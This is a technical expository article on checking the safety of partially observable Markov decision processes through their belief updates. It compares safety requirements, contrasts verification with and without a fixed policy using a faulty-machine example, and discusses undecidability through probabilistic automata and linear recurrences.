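# Verifying the safety of POMDPs through their belief dynamics, with and without a fixed policy

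## What a POMDP is and how its belief moves

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the true state of its world. At each step the agent takes an action, the state changes at random in a way that depends on the action, and the agent receives an observation that gives only partial evidence about the new state. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the framework in 1965. Operations researchers gave it its present name, and it later became a standard model in artificial intelligence. Its uses include robot navigation, machine maintenance and aircraft collision avoidance.

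Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot that finds its way around an office building. It sometimes overshoots or mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess would discard most of this information, so the robot keeps a list of probabilities, called its belief, with one for every place it might be. If some places are dangerous, one way to assess the robot's safety is to ask whether its belief can ever put too much probability on them. Answering that requires knowing exactly how a belief changes from one step to the next.

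### States, observations and beliefs

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a table of transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that the state becomes s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A POMDP adds a finite set of observations and a second table, O(s′, a, z), which gives the probability that the agent receives observation z when action a has led to state s′. Planning also requires a reward function, which scores each action in each state, but the safety questions here need only the two tables and a starting belief.

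A belief b is a vector that assigns a probability b(s) to each state s, so its entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The belief simplex is the set of all such vectors. It is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three, and has n − 1 dimensions for n states. Its corners are the beliefs that put probability 1 on a single state.

The belief replaces the whole history of actions and observations. It is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has the correct belief, knowing more about its past would tell it nothing more about the present state. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how a belief changes with a corridor of four cells, in which cell 3 is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with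 probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, it is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent can now infer that it is probably at the eastern end, even though the two cells it observed looked the same.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each belief. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which computes the belief, and a policy, which acts on it. T and O fully determine the estimator's update rule, so only the policy involves a choice.

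### Predict, then correct

Suppose that the belief is b, the agent takes action a and then receives observation z. The first step ignores the observation and asks where the action has probably taken the state. Adding up all the ways of arriving at s′ gives the prediction:

q(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), with the sum over all states s.

The second step brings in the observation through Bayes' rule. The probability of s′ given z is the probability of z given s′, times the predicted probability of s′, divided by the overall probability of z:

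b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) q(s′) / P(z | b, a), where P(z | b, a) = Σ O(s′, a, z) q(s′), with the sum over all states s′.

The denominator is the probability that the agent receives z, and dividing by it makes the new entries sum to 1. If the denominator is zero, z cannot occur after that action from that belief, and the update is undefined.

The Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object under Gaussian noise, has the same two phases. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* that for a linear system with such noise, the belief is the filter's mean and covariance, and the filter's "Predict" and "Update" phases are the belief update. But a Gaussian has a single peak, so it could not represent the robot's belief when that belief is split between the fourth floor and the seventh. A finite POMDP keeps one probability per state, so it can represent any distribution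 over the states.

### A machine that may be faulty

A two-state example makes all of this concrete. A machine is either OK or faulty, and the operator cannot see which. Let p be the belief in "faulty", so that the belief in "OK" is 1 − p and the whole simplex is the interval from 0 to 1. There are two actions:

- *Run* turns an OK machine into a faulty one with probability 0.1 and leaves a faulty machine faulty.
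- *Repair* mends a faulty machine with probability 0.9 and leaves an OK machine OK.

After either action an alarm may sound. It sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is now faulty and 0.2 if it is OK.

Write q for the predicted probability of a fault. Under run, a fault is present afterwards if it was there before, or if the machine was OK and broke, so q = p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p. Under repair, only a fault that the repair missed remains, so q = 0.1p. The correction is the same for both actions:

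- after an alarm, p′ = 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)) = 4q / (1 + 3q);
- after quiet, p′ = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)) = q / (4 − 3q).

An alarm is four times as likely from a faulty machine as from an OK one, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 4, and quiet divides them by 4.

If the agent starts from p = 0.05 and runs the machine, the prediction is q = 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.8 × 0.145 + 0.2 × 0.855 = 0.287. If it sounds, the belief in a fault rises to 0.116 / 0.287, or about 0.404. If it stays quiet, the belief falls to 0.029 / 0.713, or about 0.041. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is still 0.145, so the observation spreads the belief around the prediction without changing its average. A safety requirement that must hold whatever the agent observes must therefore be checked against 0.404, not 0.145.

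### The update as a matrix and a rescaling

The two steps combine into one matrix multiplication. For each pair of an action a and an observation z, let M(a, z) be the square matrix whose entry in row s′ and column s is O(s′, a, z) T(s, a, s′), the joint probability of moving from s to s′ and receiving z. Then, as Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Restricted Value Iteration*, write it,

b′ = M(a, z) b / P(z | b, a),

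and the divisor is the sum of the entries of M(a, z) b. No entry of the matrix is negative. For the machine, with OK first and faulty second, run followed by an alarm has the rows (0.18, 0) and (0.08, 0.8). Multiplying the belief (0.95, 0.05) by this matrix gives (0.171, 0.116). The entries sum to 0.287, and dividing by that sum gives the 0.404 from before.

Over several steps, one can multiply by all the matrices and rescale once at the end, because the intermediate divisors cancel. If the operator repairs the machine after that alarm and then hears nothing, the matrix for repair and quiet, with rows (0.8, 0.72) and (0, 0.02), takes (0.171, 0.116) to about (0.2203, 0.0023). The sum of these entries, about 0.223, is the probability of hearing an alarm and then quiet under those two actions. Dividing the second entry by this sum gives a belief in a fault of about 0.010.

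### Why convex sets stay convex

Division makes the update nonlinear, but only mildly so. Take two beliefs b₁ and b₂ from which the observation z is possible, and let m₁ and m₂ be the probabilities of z from each. A belief on the segment between them has the form (1 − μ)b₁ + μb₂ with μ between 0 and 1. Multiplication by M(a, z) is linear, so the product is (1 − μ)m₁b₁′ + μm₂b₂′, where b₁′ and b₂′ are the updated endpoints. Dividing by the sum of its entries gives

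(1 − w)b₁′ + wb₂′, with w = μm₂ / ((1 − μ)m₁ + μm₂).

The new weight w runs from 0 to 1 as μ does, so the update maps the segment from b₁ to b₂ onto the segment from b₁′ to b₂′, which may be a single point. The update changes the spacing of beliefs along the segment because the endpoint that makes the observation more likely gets more weight. For the machine under run and alarm, p = 0 goes to 0.308 and p = 1 stays at 1, while the midpoint p = 0.5 goes to 0.830, well above the middle of the new interval. If z is impossible from one of the endpoints, the update is undefined there and every other belief on the segment goes to the same point.

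A set is convex when it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the image of a convex set under one action and one observation is also convex. The lecture slides *Convex sets* give the same result for any function that divides one affine expression by another with a positive denominator. To update a convex set with finitely many corners, one can therefore update the corners and take the convex hull of the results. For example, all beliefs from 0 to 0.05 land between 0.308 and 0.404 after the action "run" and an alarm.

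Zhang and Zhang prove the corresponding result for the whole simplex: its image is the convex hull of the updated corners, excluding any corner from which the observation is impossible. The image can have fewer dimensions than the simplex. In their three-state example, the simplex is a triangle and its image is the line segment from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The weights in the printed proof omit a factor. The weight on the updated corner for state s should be b(s) times the probability of z from that corner, divided by P(z | b, a). The paper also wrongly treats a non-invertible matrix as necessary for the image to be smaller than the simplex. Invertibility ensures only that different beliefs remain different after the update. In the machine example, the matrix for run and alarm is invertible (its determinant is 0.144), yet no belief below 0.308 is in the image.

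Convexity holds for one action-observation pair at a time, and the union over several pairs need not be convex. For example, from the single belief 0.05, one run leads to either 0.041 or 0.404, and to nothing between them. The argument also relies on exact observation probabilities. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) studies models that give only a range for each of these probabilities. In these models, the prediction step still preserves convexity, but the correction step multiplies two uncertain quantities and then normalises, so the set of possible new beliefs may no longer be convex after one update.

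### The belief as a switched system

In control theory a switched system is one with several update rules, called modes, and a signal that determines which rule applies at each moment. A car with a gearbox is a familiar case. Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, observe that the belief update has this form. They write it as

b(t) = f_a(b(t − 1), z(t)),

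where the action a selects the mode and the observation z enters as an input. An overlapping group had made the same observation earlier that year, in Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates*, for a notion of privacy that depends on beliefs about a system's state.

The machine has two modes with two possible inputs each, which makes four formulas.

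| Action (mode) | Observation (input) | New belief in a fault | From p = 0.05 | From all p in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | alarm | (0.4 + 3.6p) / (1.3 + 2.7p) | 0.404 | 0.308 to 1 |
| run | quiet | (0.1 + 0.9p) / (3.7 − 2.7p) | 0.041 | 0.027 to 1 |
| repair | alarm | 0.4p / (1 + 0.3p) | 0.020 | 0 to 0.308 |
| repair | quiet | 0.1p / (4 − 0.3p) | 0.001 | 0 to 0.027 |

The input here is the observation, which the agent does not control. It arrives at random, with probabilities that depend on the belief and the action. A check that has to cover every possible observation treats it as a control engineer would treat a disturbance. If the operator keeps running the machine, p climbs towards 1 when the alarm sounds every time. When every reading is quiet, p settles near 0.037 rather than falling to 0, because each run brings a new risk of a fault.

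A POMDP's hidden state moves at random, but once the action and the observation are known, the belief moves deterministically, by an explicit ratio of polynomials. Listing the possible beliefs soon becomes impractical, because with two actions and two observations there are 4 action-observation sequences after one step and 4¹⁰, more than a million, after ten. Treating the belief as a switched system lets us instead ask whether it can enter a forbidden region, a question control theorists have long studied for such systems. They have studied it both when the modes may come in any order, which corresponds to checking a POMDP's safety without a fixed policy, and when the system's position determines the mode, which corresponds to checking it with one.

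### How a policy can be stored

A policy assigns an action to each of infinitely many beliefs, so a computer needs a finite description of it. One common form is a list of alpha vectors. Each vector is paired with an action and has one entry per state, which estimates the long-run reward of starting with that action when that state is the true one. The agent scores each vector by its inner product with the current belief and takes the action paired with the highest-scoring vector. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) applies this rule. In an invented example, run has the vector (10, 0) and repair has (8, 6), again with OK first. Run scores 10(1 − p) and repair scores 8 − 2p, so the policy runs the machine while p is below 0.25 and repairs it above that. In general, the beliefs at which a given vector scores highest form a region with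 flat sides.

A finite-state controller chooses actions without computing a belief. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of memory states, a rule that picks an action (possibly at random) from the memory state and the observation, and a rule that updates the memory. For example, "Repair after two alarms in a row, otherwise run" needs two memory states, one for each possible previous reading. The same memory state can occur with many different beliefs, so a belief-space check has to track both together. But the controller and the POMDP jointly form an ordinary Markov chain, whose expected reward can be found by solving a system of linear equations.

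Neural networks are the third option. A recurrent network's memory is a vector of real numbers that it carries from step to step, so it has infinitely many possible memory states. Hudák and colleagues note that computing such a policy's value exactly is intractable in general, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation. Their method trains a recurrent network, then extracts a finite-state controller that imitates it and can be evaluated exactly. Other designs feed the network a summary of the belief. In *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), a policy network reads a learned encoding of the belief and proposes action probabilities, which a tree search refines before the agent acts. There are still regions in which such an agent takes each action, but they aren't written down, so a verifier would have to recover them from the network and the search procedure.

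## Stating the safety requirement

Checking whether the belief can enter a forbidden region requires first deciding which region to forbid. Let U be the set of unsafe states, and write b_t(U) for the total belief in them at time t, the sum of b_t(s) over the states s in U. In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi and colleagues set a threshold λ and define safety at a single time τ as

b_τ(U) ≤ λ,

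and safety for all time as b_t(U) ≤ λ for every t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The forbidden region consists of the beliefs with b(U) > λ, which a flat cut separates from the rest of the simplex. For the machine, U contains only "faulty", and the forbidden region is the part of the interval above λ.

The belief depends on what the agent has observed, so the inequality must hold after every observation sequence that has positive probability. Requiring the inequality at all times is also stricter than requiring it at a single time τ. Suppose the operator starts from p = 0.05, runs the machine once and then repairs it, with λ = 0.2. An alarm after the run raises the belief to 0.404, which violates the requirement at time 1. At time 2 the belief is at most 0.144, even if the alarm sounds twice, so the requirement at τ = 2 holds.

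Ahmadi and colleagues describe the safety requirement as a limit on the probability of reaching the unsafe states, but their formula instead limits the probability that the current state is unsafe, given the observations so far.

### Four different requirements

A designer might want any of four guarantees. The table compares them for one run of the machine from p = 0.05.

| Requirement | Condition | Machine |
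|---|---|---|
| Belief threshold | b_t(U) ≤ λ at every time, after every possible observation sequence | 0.404 or 0.041 |
| Average | the probability that the state is in U at time t is at most λ, for every t | 0.145 |
| Ever unsafe | the probability that the state is in U at least once is at most λ | 0.145 |
| Never unsafe | that probability is 0 | violated |

The two middle figures agree only because running the machine never removes a fault.

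The belief threshold implies the average bound. The probability of being unsafe at time t is the mean of b_t(U) over all observation sequences, weighted by their probabilities. If every b_t(U) is at most λ, so is the mean. The ever-unsafe bound also implies the average bound, since a system that is unsafe at time t is unsafe at least once. A system that is never unsafe meets all the other requirements.

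For λ strictly between 0 and 1, no other implication holds in general. For example, with λ = 0.2, a mission of one run meets the average and ever-unsafe bounds but fails the belief threshold. However, when the probability of ever being unsafe is small, b_t(U) is rarely high. If ε is the probability of ever being unsafe, then the probability that b_t(U) ever exceeds λ is at most ε/λ, because the state is unsafe with probability above λ when b_t(U) first exceeds λ. For the machine with λ = 0.4, this bound is 0.145/0.4, or about 0.36. The actual probability is 0.287, which is the probability of an alarm.

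At λ = 0 all four requirements coincide. If b_t(U) is positive after even one possible observation sequence, the probability of being unsafe at time t is positive. Conversely, if the probability of being unsafe is zero at each time, the probability of ever being unsafe is also zero. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning to treat the never-unsafe requirement as a game in which an adversary picks every random outcome. The requirement depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are.

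Whether a system meets a belief threshold also depends on its sensor. Without the alarm, the belief after one run is always 0.145, which passes at λ = 0.2. With a perfect alarm, the belief jumps to 1 whenever the machine is faulty, which fails for every λ below 1, even though the machine is equally reliable. In the models that Chakraborty and colleagues study, the agent recognises a bad state by its observation, so a belief threshold below 1 would require the agent never to be in a bad state. They instead bound the probability of ever being in one.

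### Low beliefs and a certain breakdown

Suppose the operator runs the machine when p is at most 0.05 and repairs it otherwise. A run then leads to a belief of at most 0.404, and a repair always lowers the belief, even if the alarm sounds. Starting from 0.05, the belief therefore never exceeds 0.404, so the machine meets the belief threshold with λ = 0.41 for all time.

Yet the machine eventually breaks down with probability one. After the worst run, three repairs, each with an alarm, lower the belief from 0.404 to 0.144, 0.055 and then 0.022, and the operator runs the machine again. At least one step in every four is therefore a run, and each run breaks a working machine with probability 0.1. The probability of no fault through k runs is at most 0.9^k, which is about 1 in 100 after 44 runs and tends to zero as k grows.

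Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) draw the same distinction for robots in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*. They warn that if a guarantee covers each moment separately, the probability that a whole trajectory is safe tends to zero (the paper misprints "safe" as "unsafe"). This is common but not inevitable. For example, if the only danger is a defect that is either present from the start or never appears, the probability of staying safe never falls below its initial value.

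Over a finite mission with N + 1 time points, the belief threshold limits the probability of ever being unsafe to (N + 1)λ, because the probability of a union of events is at most the sum of their probabilities. This bound cannot be improved in general. For example, a carousel has ten positions, one of them unsafe, and advances one position at each step. A rider who cannot see and is equally likely to start anywhere has a belief of 0.1 in the unsafe position at every time point, but is certain to have visited it by the tenth.

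An agent can keep its risk bounded over an unlimited time only if there is somewhere it can stay safe forever. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that sees only the colour of its cell. It tries to move right three times. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. With probability 0.9³ = 0.729, it reaches a column where it can move up and down forever without risk, so it meets a requirement to stay safe with probability above 0.7. They also prove that a run will enter a bad state with probability one if it never reaches a belief from which some policy is surely safe.

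### Recording a visit with a flag

The belief in "faulty" cannot show whether the machine has ever been faulty, because a repair lowers it even if the machine was faulty earlier. Adding a flag to the state solves this. The flag is 1 if the state has been in U at any time so far, including the start, and 0 otherwise. "Unsafe at least once by time N" then means "flag equal to 1 at time N", which depends only on the current state of the larger POMDP.

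In *Optimal Control of Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Ding, Abate and Tomlin prove this equivalence for systems that mix discrete modes with continuous quantities such as temperature. They assign each time step a 1 if the state is safe and a 0 otherwise. The product of these numbers is 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of staying safe. Their flag stores the product up to the previous step, so the final test needs only the flag and the current state. For a POMDP, the flag doubles the number of states.

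Only three of the machine's four combinations of state and flag are possible, because a faulty machine cannot have a flag of 0. They are clean (never faulty), mended and faulty, with initial probabilities 0.95, 0 and 0.05. After a run and an alarm, the probabilities are 0.596, 0 and 0.404. After a repair and then quiet, they are 0.614, 0.375 and 0.010. The belief that the machine is faulty is now 0.010, but the belief that it has ever been faulty is 0.386. This second belief has fallen from 0.404, even though the flag cannot return to 0, because quiet is slightly more likely if the machine never broke.

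The usual belief is a sufficient statistic when the objective is a sum of rewards over time. In *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lesser and Oishi (2014) point out that it is not sufficient for safety, where the objective is a product. They replace it with the joint probability that the system is in a given state now and that all earlier states were safe. The update is the same as for the usual belief, except that the prediction step sums only over safe states, so the entries need not add up to 1.

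An example from Ding and colleagues shows why this matters. Four positions lie in a row, and only the middle two are safe. The agent starts in each position with equal probability. It moves one place left or right, staying put if it is already at that end, and a sensor reports the correct half of the row with probability α = 0.8. Suppose the sensor reports "left", the agent moves right, and the sensor reports "left" again. The ordinary belief is then 0.727 in position 2, 0.182 in position 3 and 0.091 in position 4. Position 2 is the most likely, which suggests moving right. But the agent can be there only if it started in position 1, which is unsafe. The only runs that are still safe are in position 3, and moving right would take them to the unsafe position 4. The optimal policy compares the probabilities of being in positions 2 and 3 after a safe history, so it moves left.

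That policy was designed to maximise safety. An existing policy must still act on the original belief during verification, because otherwise we would be checking a different policy. The original belief in a state is the sum of the enlarged beliefs for that state with flag 0 and flag 1. Since the flag affects neither the state transitions nor the observations, this sum follows the original belief update. For an alpha-vector policy, we repeat each entry for both flag values, so the machine's vector (10, 0) for "run" becomes (10, 10, 0) for clean, mended and faulty.

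Requiring the belief in a raised flag to stay below λ after every observation sequence is stricter than bounding the probability of ever being unsafe. That probability is the average flag belief at the end of the mission. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025) similarly takes the probability that the whole trajectory was safe and averages it over future observations.

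### Rewards and secrets as forbidden regions

Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a requirement on total expected reward. The expected reward of action a at belief b is r(b, a), the sum of b(s)R(s, a) over all states s, and they require the total of r(b_t, a_t) from time 0 to τ to be at most γ. Because this is an upper bound, R is best read as a penalty. They split γ into a limit for each step and define that step's forbidden region as the beliefs at which the chosen action's expected penalty exceeds the limit. If the belief avoids all these regions, the total stays within γ.

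The result depends on how the budget is divided. Suppose that running a faulty machine costs 10, running a working one costs nothing, and the operator runs the machine twice from p = 0.05 with γ = 6. The expected cost is 0.5 for the first run and 4.04 for the second, which follows an alarm, so the total is within γ. With equal budgets of 3, the machine may not run when p is above 0.3, so the plan fails the check. With budgets of 1 and 5, the limits on p are 0.1 for the first run and 0.5 for the second, so the plan passes. A failed check may therefore mean only that the budgets were badly chosen. Adding the running total to the system as an extra variable would avoid this problem but make the system larger.

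A privacy requirement has the same form as the belief threshold, but the belief is an outsider's. In *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates*, Ahmadi and colleagues consider an intruder who knows the model, sees the actions and perhaps the observations, and tries to infer whether the system is in a secret state. The intruder's total belief in the secret states must never exceed λ. This threshold suits privacy particularly well because the intruder's confidence is itself the harm. An older notion, current-state opacity, counts a breach only when the intruder is certain. Other measures average the leak over time, which can hide a moment of high confidence. If a competitor hears the machine's alarm after each of two runs from p = 0.05, their belief in a fault reaches 0.776. Their average belief over all observations is only 0.231, but the probability of hearing both alarms is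 about 0.14.

### Choosing the requirement and λ

If a single visit to an unsafe state is irreversible, as in a collision, the requirement should bound the probability of ever being unsafe, with a flag and a stated mission length. An average bound suits a large fleet whose owner cares about the share of machines that are faulty at any time. The belief threshold suits an agent that can recover from an unsafe state and must justify each decision by what it knows at that moment. It is unsuitable for comparing sensors, because a better sensor can make a system fail this requirement.

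Comparing costs is one way to choose λ. If a repair costs 1 and running a faulty machine costs 20, running the machine is worthwhile only while 20p is below 1, which suggests λ = 0.05. But a run followed by an alarm leaves p at 0.308 or higher, whatever its starting value, so no policy that ever runs the machine can meet this threshold. The sensible requirement is to forbid *running* the machine when p exceeds 0.05, rather than to forbid the belief itself. The operator must then repair the machine after an alarm, but the alarm does not count as a violation.

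For a mission with N + 1 time points and a total tolerance δ, setting λ = δ/(N + 1) is always sufficient. A total tolerance of 0.05 over 100 time points gives λ = 0.0005. Vahs and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities of staying safe in each of the M intervals between measurements, which is sound if each interval's guarantee holds given safety in all the earlier ones. The tolerance per interval should then be 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M), again about 0.0005 for M = 100. The formula printed in their paper, 1 − δ^(1/M), gives about 0.03, which would guarantee only a 0.05 probability of a safe mission rather than 0.95.

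A designer can also limit the remaining risk at every belief. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) requires that the trajectory from each belief before the end of the plan be safe with at least a minimum probability. It uses the same minimum throughout and leaves open how to vary it with the depth of the plan.

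## The two verification problems and what each asks

The belief threshold limits b_t(U) after every possible observation sequence. But the belief also depends on the actions, so a verifier has to decide which action sequences to cover. In their 2018 paper on uncertain POMDPs, Ahmadi and colleagues distinguish verification without a policy from verification under a given policy π. For an initial belief b₀, unsafe states U and a threshold λ, this gives two problems:

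- The **no-policy problem** is to decide whether b_t(U) ≤ λ for every time t, every sequence of t actions, and every sequence of t observations that has positive probability under those actions.
- The **fixed-policy problem** is to decide whether b_t(U) ≤ λ for every time t and every sequence of t observations that has positive probability when the agent takes action π(b) at each belief b.

Without a policy, the reachable belief set R(b₀) is the smallest set that contains b₀ and, for every belief b in the set, also contains f_a(b, z) for every action a and every observation z that can follow. With a policy π, the set R^π(b₀) is defined the same way, but using only the action a = π(b) at each belief b. In either problem, the system is safe if the corresponding set contains no belief with b(U) > λ.

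An example from Ahmadi and colleagues' *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* shows how much the two sets can differ. It has two states, q₁ and q₂, one action that keeps the current state, another that switches to the other state, and a sensor that reports the state. The policy keeps the current state when the belief in q₁ is at most ε, and switches otherwise. Suppose that q₁ is unsafe, the sensor is exact and the agent starts out certain that it is in q₂. Under the policy it stays in q₂, so R^π(b₀) is a single belief. Without a fixed policy, it can switch to q₁, so R(b₀) contains both corners of the simplex and the system is unsafe for every λ below 1.

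### What one answer implies about the other

Every belief that a policy can reach is also reachable when any action is allowed, so R^π(b₀) lies inside R(b₀). A "safe" answer to the no-policy problem therefore covers every policy. Conversely, a single unsafe policy refutes no-policy safety.

Conversely, if the no-policy check fails, some policy is unsafe. A shortest sequence of actions and observations from b₀ to a forbidden belief never repeats a belief, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. A policy can therefore take the required action at each belief on the way, so the forbidden belief is reachable under that policy. R(b₀) is therefore the union of the sets R^π(b₀) over all policies. It is also the reachable belief set of an agent that picks every action at random, since such an agent can produce any action sequence.

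A failed no-policy check does not mean that every policy is unsafe. Whether a safe policy exists is a separate problem, called synthesis.

### The machine at λ = 0.65

The two problems have different answers for the faulty machine when λ = 0.65. Starting from p = 0.05, two runs, each followed by an alarm, raise the belief in a fault to 0.404 and then 0.776, so the no-policy check fails at time 2.

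Now suppose the operator follows the policy "run if p is at most 0.2, otherwise repair". The belief after a run and an alarm increases with p, so the worst case is a run from p = 0.2. The prediction is q = 0.28, and the new belief is 1.12/1.84 = 14/23, or about 0.609. A quiet reading gives a lower belief. A repair brings the belief to at most 0.308, wherever it started. No step can therefore take p above 14/23, so the policy is safe for all time. The sequence that made the no-policy check fail never occurs under this policy, because at 0.404 the operator repairs the machine instead of running it again.

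### Counting sequences over a fixed horizon

If the mission has a fixed length τ and starts from one known belief, a computer can solve either problem by listing every sequence. With |A| actions and |Z| observations, the no-policy check branches on both the action and the observation at each step, which gives (|A||Z|)^τ sequences. The fixed-policy check branches only on the observation, which gives |Z|^τ. For the machine over ten steps, fixing the policy cuts the number of sequences from 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

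A million sequences is far fewer than the number of policies. A policy that may use the whole history chooses an action for each of the 1,023 observation histories that can arise before the tenth action, so the machine has 2¹⁰²³ such policies. The no-policy check covers them all because the belief at the end of one branch does not depend on what the agent would have done on other branches.

The initial belief is often uncertain. If it lies in a convex set with finitely many corners, the check without a policy only needs to start from those corners, because the update keeps convex sets convex and b(U) is always largest at an updated corner. This shortcut can fail under a fixed policy, because different initial beliefs may lead to different actions.

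Checking the threshold at a fixed time τ from one initial belief is decidable, because the enumeration always finishes and, with rational probabilities, involves no rounding. In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi and colleagues incorrectly write that doing this check by solving the POMDP directly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. The 2018 paper calls the same task PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That result is known for finding the *best* policy over a finite horizon, and the belief-threshold check is probably easier. A violation is a single sequence of τ steps, which a computer can confirm with τ matrix multiplications, whereas a policy needs a branch for every observation.

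### Unlimited time without a policy

Undecidability arises when the mission has no end. A search through longer and longer sequences will eventually find a violation if one exists, but it will never stop on its own if the system is safe.

The standard proof concerns a blind POMDP, whose observations carry no information, and comes from the theory of probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters, each with its own transition matrix. The probability that it accepts the string is the probability that it ends in an accepting state. The strict emptiness problem is to decide whether every string has an acceptance probability of at most a given cutpoint λ. If we treat the letters as actions, the starting distribution as b₀ and the accepting states as U, the acceptance probability of a string is b_t(U) after those actions. The automaton is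 therefore empty exactly when the blind POMDP is safe without a policy.

In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Rote (2024) proves that this problem is undecidable for every fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1. Two matrices are enough for undecidability, and their entries can all be 0, ½ or 1. Rote credits the first proof to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969, although later authors usually attribute it to a 1971 book by Azaria Paz.

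One way to prove the result starts from Post's correspondence problem, a word puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. The input is a list of word pairs. The task is to find a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined together, spell the same string as their second words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking the first pair and then the second spells "aba" both ways. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, encodes the two letters as the digits 11 and 12 and treats each string as a decimal fraction. He then builds a matrix for each pair so that multiplying the matrices joins the words. If the joined strings are v and w, and |v| is the number of digits in v, a fixed start vector and end vector extract the number

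10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²

from the product. This number is positive when v = w and negative otherwise. In the example, the first pair alone has v = 11 and w = 1112, which gives about −4 × 10⁻⁷. Both pairs together have v = w = 111211, which gives about 10⁻¹⁴. The rest of the proof turns these matrices into genuine transition matrices and moves the cutpoint from zero to λ. An action sequence then pushes the belief above λ exactly when it solves the puzzle, so an algorithm for the no-policy problem would solve every such puzzle.

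Undecidability holds even for small systems, with seven states and four actions when λ = 1/7, or 18 states and two actions when λ = 1/18. Rote also gives a seven-state automaton with fixed transition matrices for which no algorithm can tell which starting distributions are safe.

Allowing a tolerance much wider than margins such as 10⁻¹⁴ does not make the problem solvable in general. Rote also presents a 1989 proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, in which the string should record the run of a simple computer with two counters, and the automaton uses coin flips to test whether the record is correct. The automaton can be built so that, for an arbitrarily small ε, either some string is accepted with probability above 1 − ε or every string is accepted with probability below ε. No algorithm can always determine which case holds, so even distinguishing near-certain danger from almost none is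 undecidable.

Tolerance does help if the influence of past beliefs fades over time. In Rote's seven-state construction, every entry of every matrix is positive and all rows and columns sum to 1. Each action therefore brings the belief closer, by at least a fixed factor, to the uniform distribution, which gives each state probability 1/7. For any λ above 1/7, one could compute a time after which the probability of the unsafe state must be below λ, then check the finitely many action sequences before it. Verifying the construction is hard only because the limiting probability of its single unsafe state is exactly λ.

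Undecidability also means any method that proves safety with certificates a computer can check, including the barrier certificates of the next section, must miss some safe POMDPs. If every safe POMDP had such a certificate, we could decide the problem by searching for a certificate and a violation in parallel, since one of the two searches would always succeed.

### Unlimited time with a policy

Fixing the policy removes the choice of actions, but the problem can still be hard. The simplest case has one action and one observation, so there is only one policy. The belief then follows a single path, b_t = T^t b₀, where T is the transition matrix whose columns correspond to the previous states. Each b_t is the state distribution of an ordinary Markov chain at time t, and the task is to decide whether the probability of U ever exceeds λ.

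Suppose the machine has no alarm and the operator always runs it. The belief in a fault goes from 0.05 to 0.145, then 0.2305, and each later value is 1.9 times the last minus 0.9 times the one before. It first exceeds 0.65 after the tenth run. A sequence in which each term is a fixed combination of the previous k terms is a linear recurrence of order k. For any chain with n states, the safety margin λ − b_t(U) satisfies a linear recurrence of order at most n. The Positivity Problem is to decide whether every term of such a sequence is non-negative. According to *Positivity of arbitrary-order P-recursive sequences with a unique dominant root* (2026), mathematicians have solved it only for order 5 or less, and for order 9 or less if the recurrence is simple, meaning its characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots. An algorithm can therefore always decide whether the margin stays non-negative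 for a chain with up to five states.

The closely related Skolem Problem is to decide whether some term equals zero. If an integer sequence u_n is a linear recurrence, so is u_n² − 1, which is never negative exactly when u_n has no zero. A general solution to Positivity would therefore also solve Skolem. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (September 2026) describes the Skolem Problem as decidable up to order 4 and open from order 5. *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2023) cites a construction that translates these problems back into Markov chains, turning a recurrence of order k into a chain of order 4k + 5. A general method for the fixed-policy problem would thus settle number-theoretic questions that have been open for decades.

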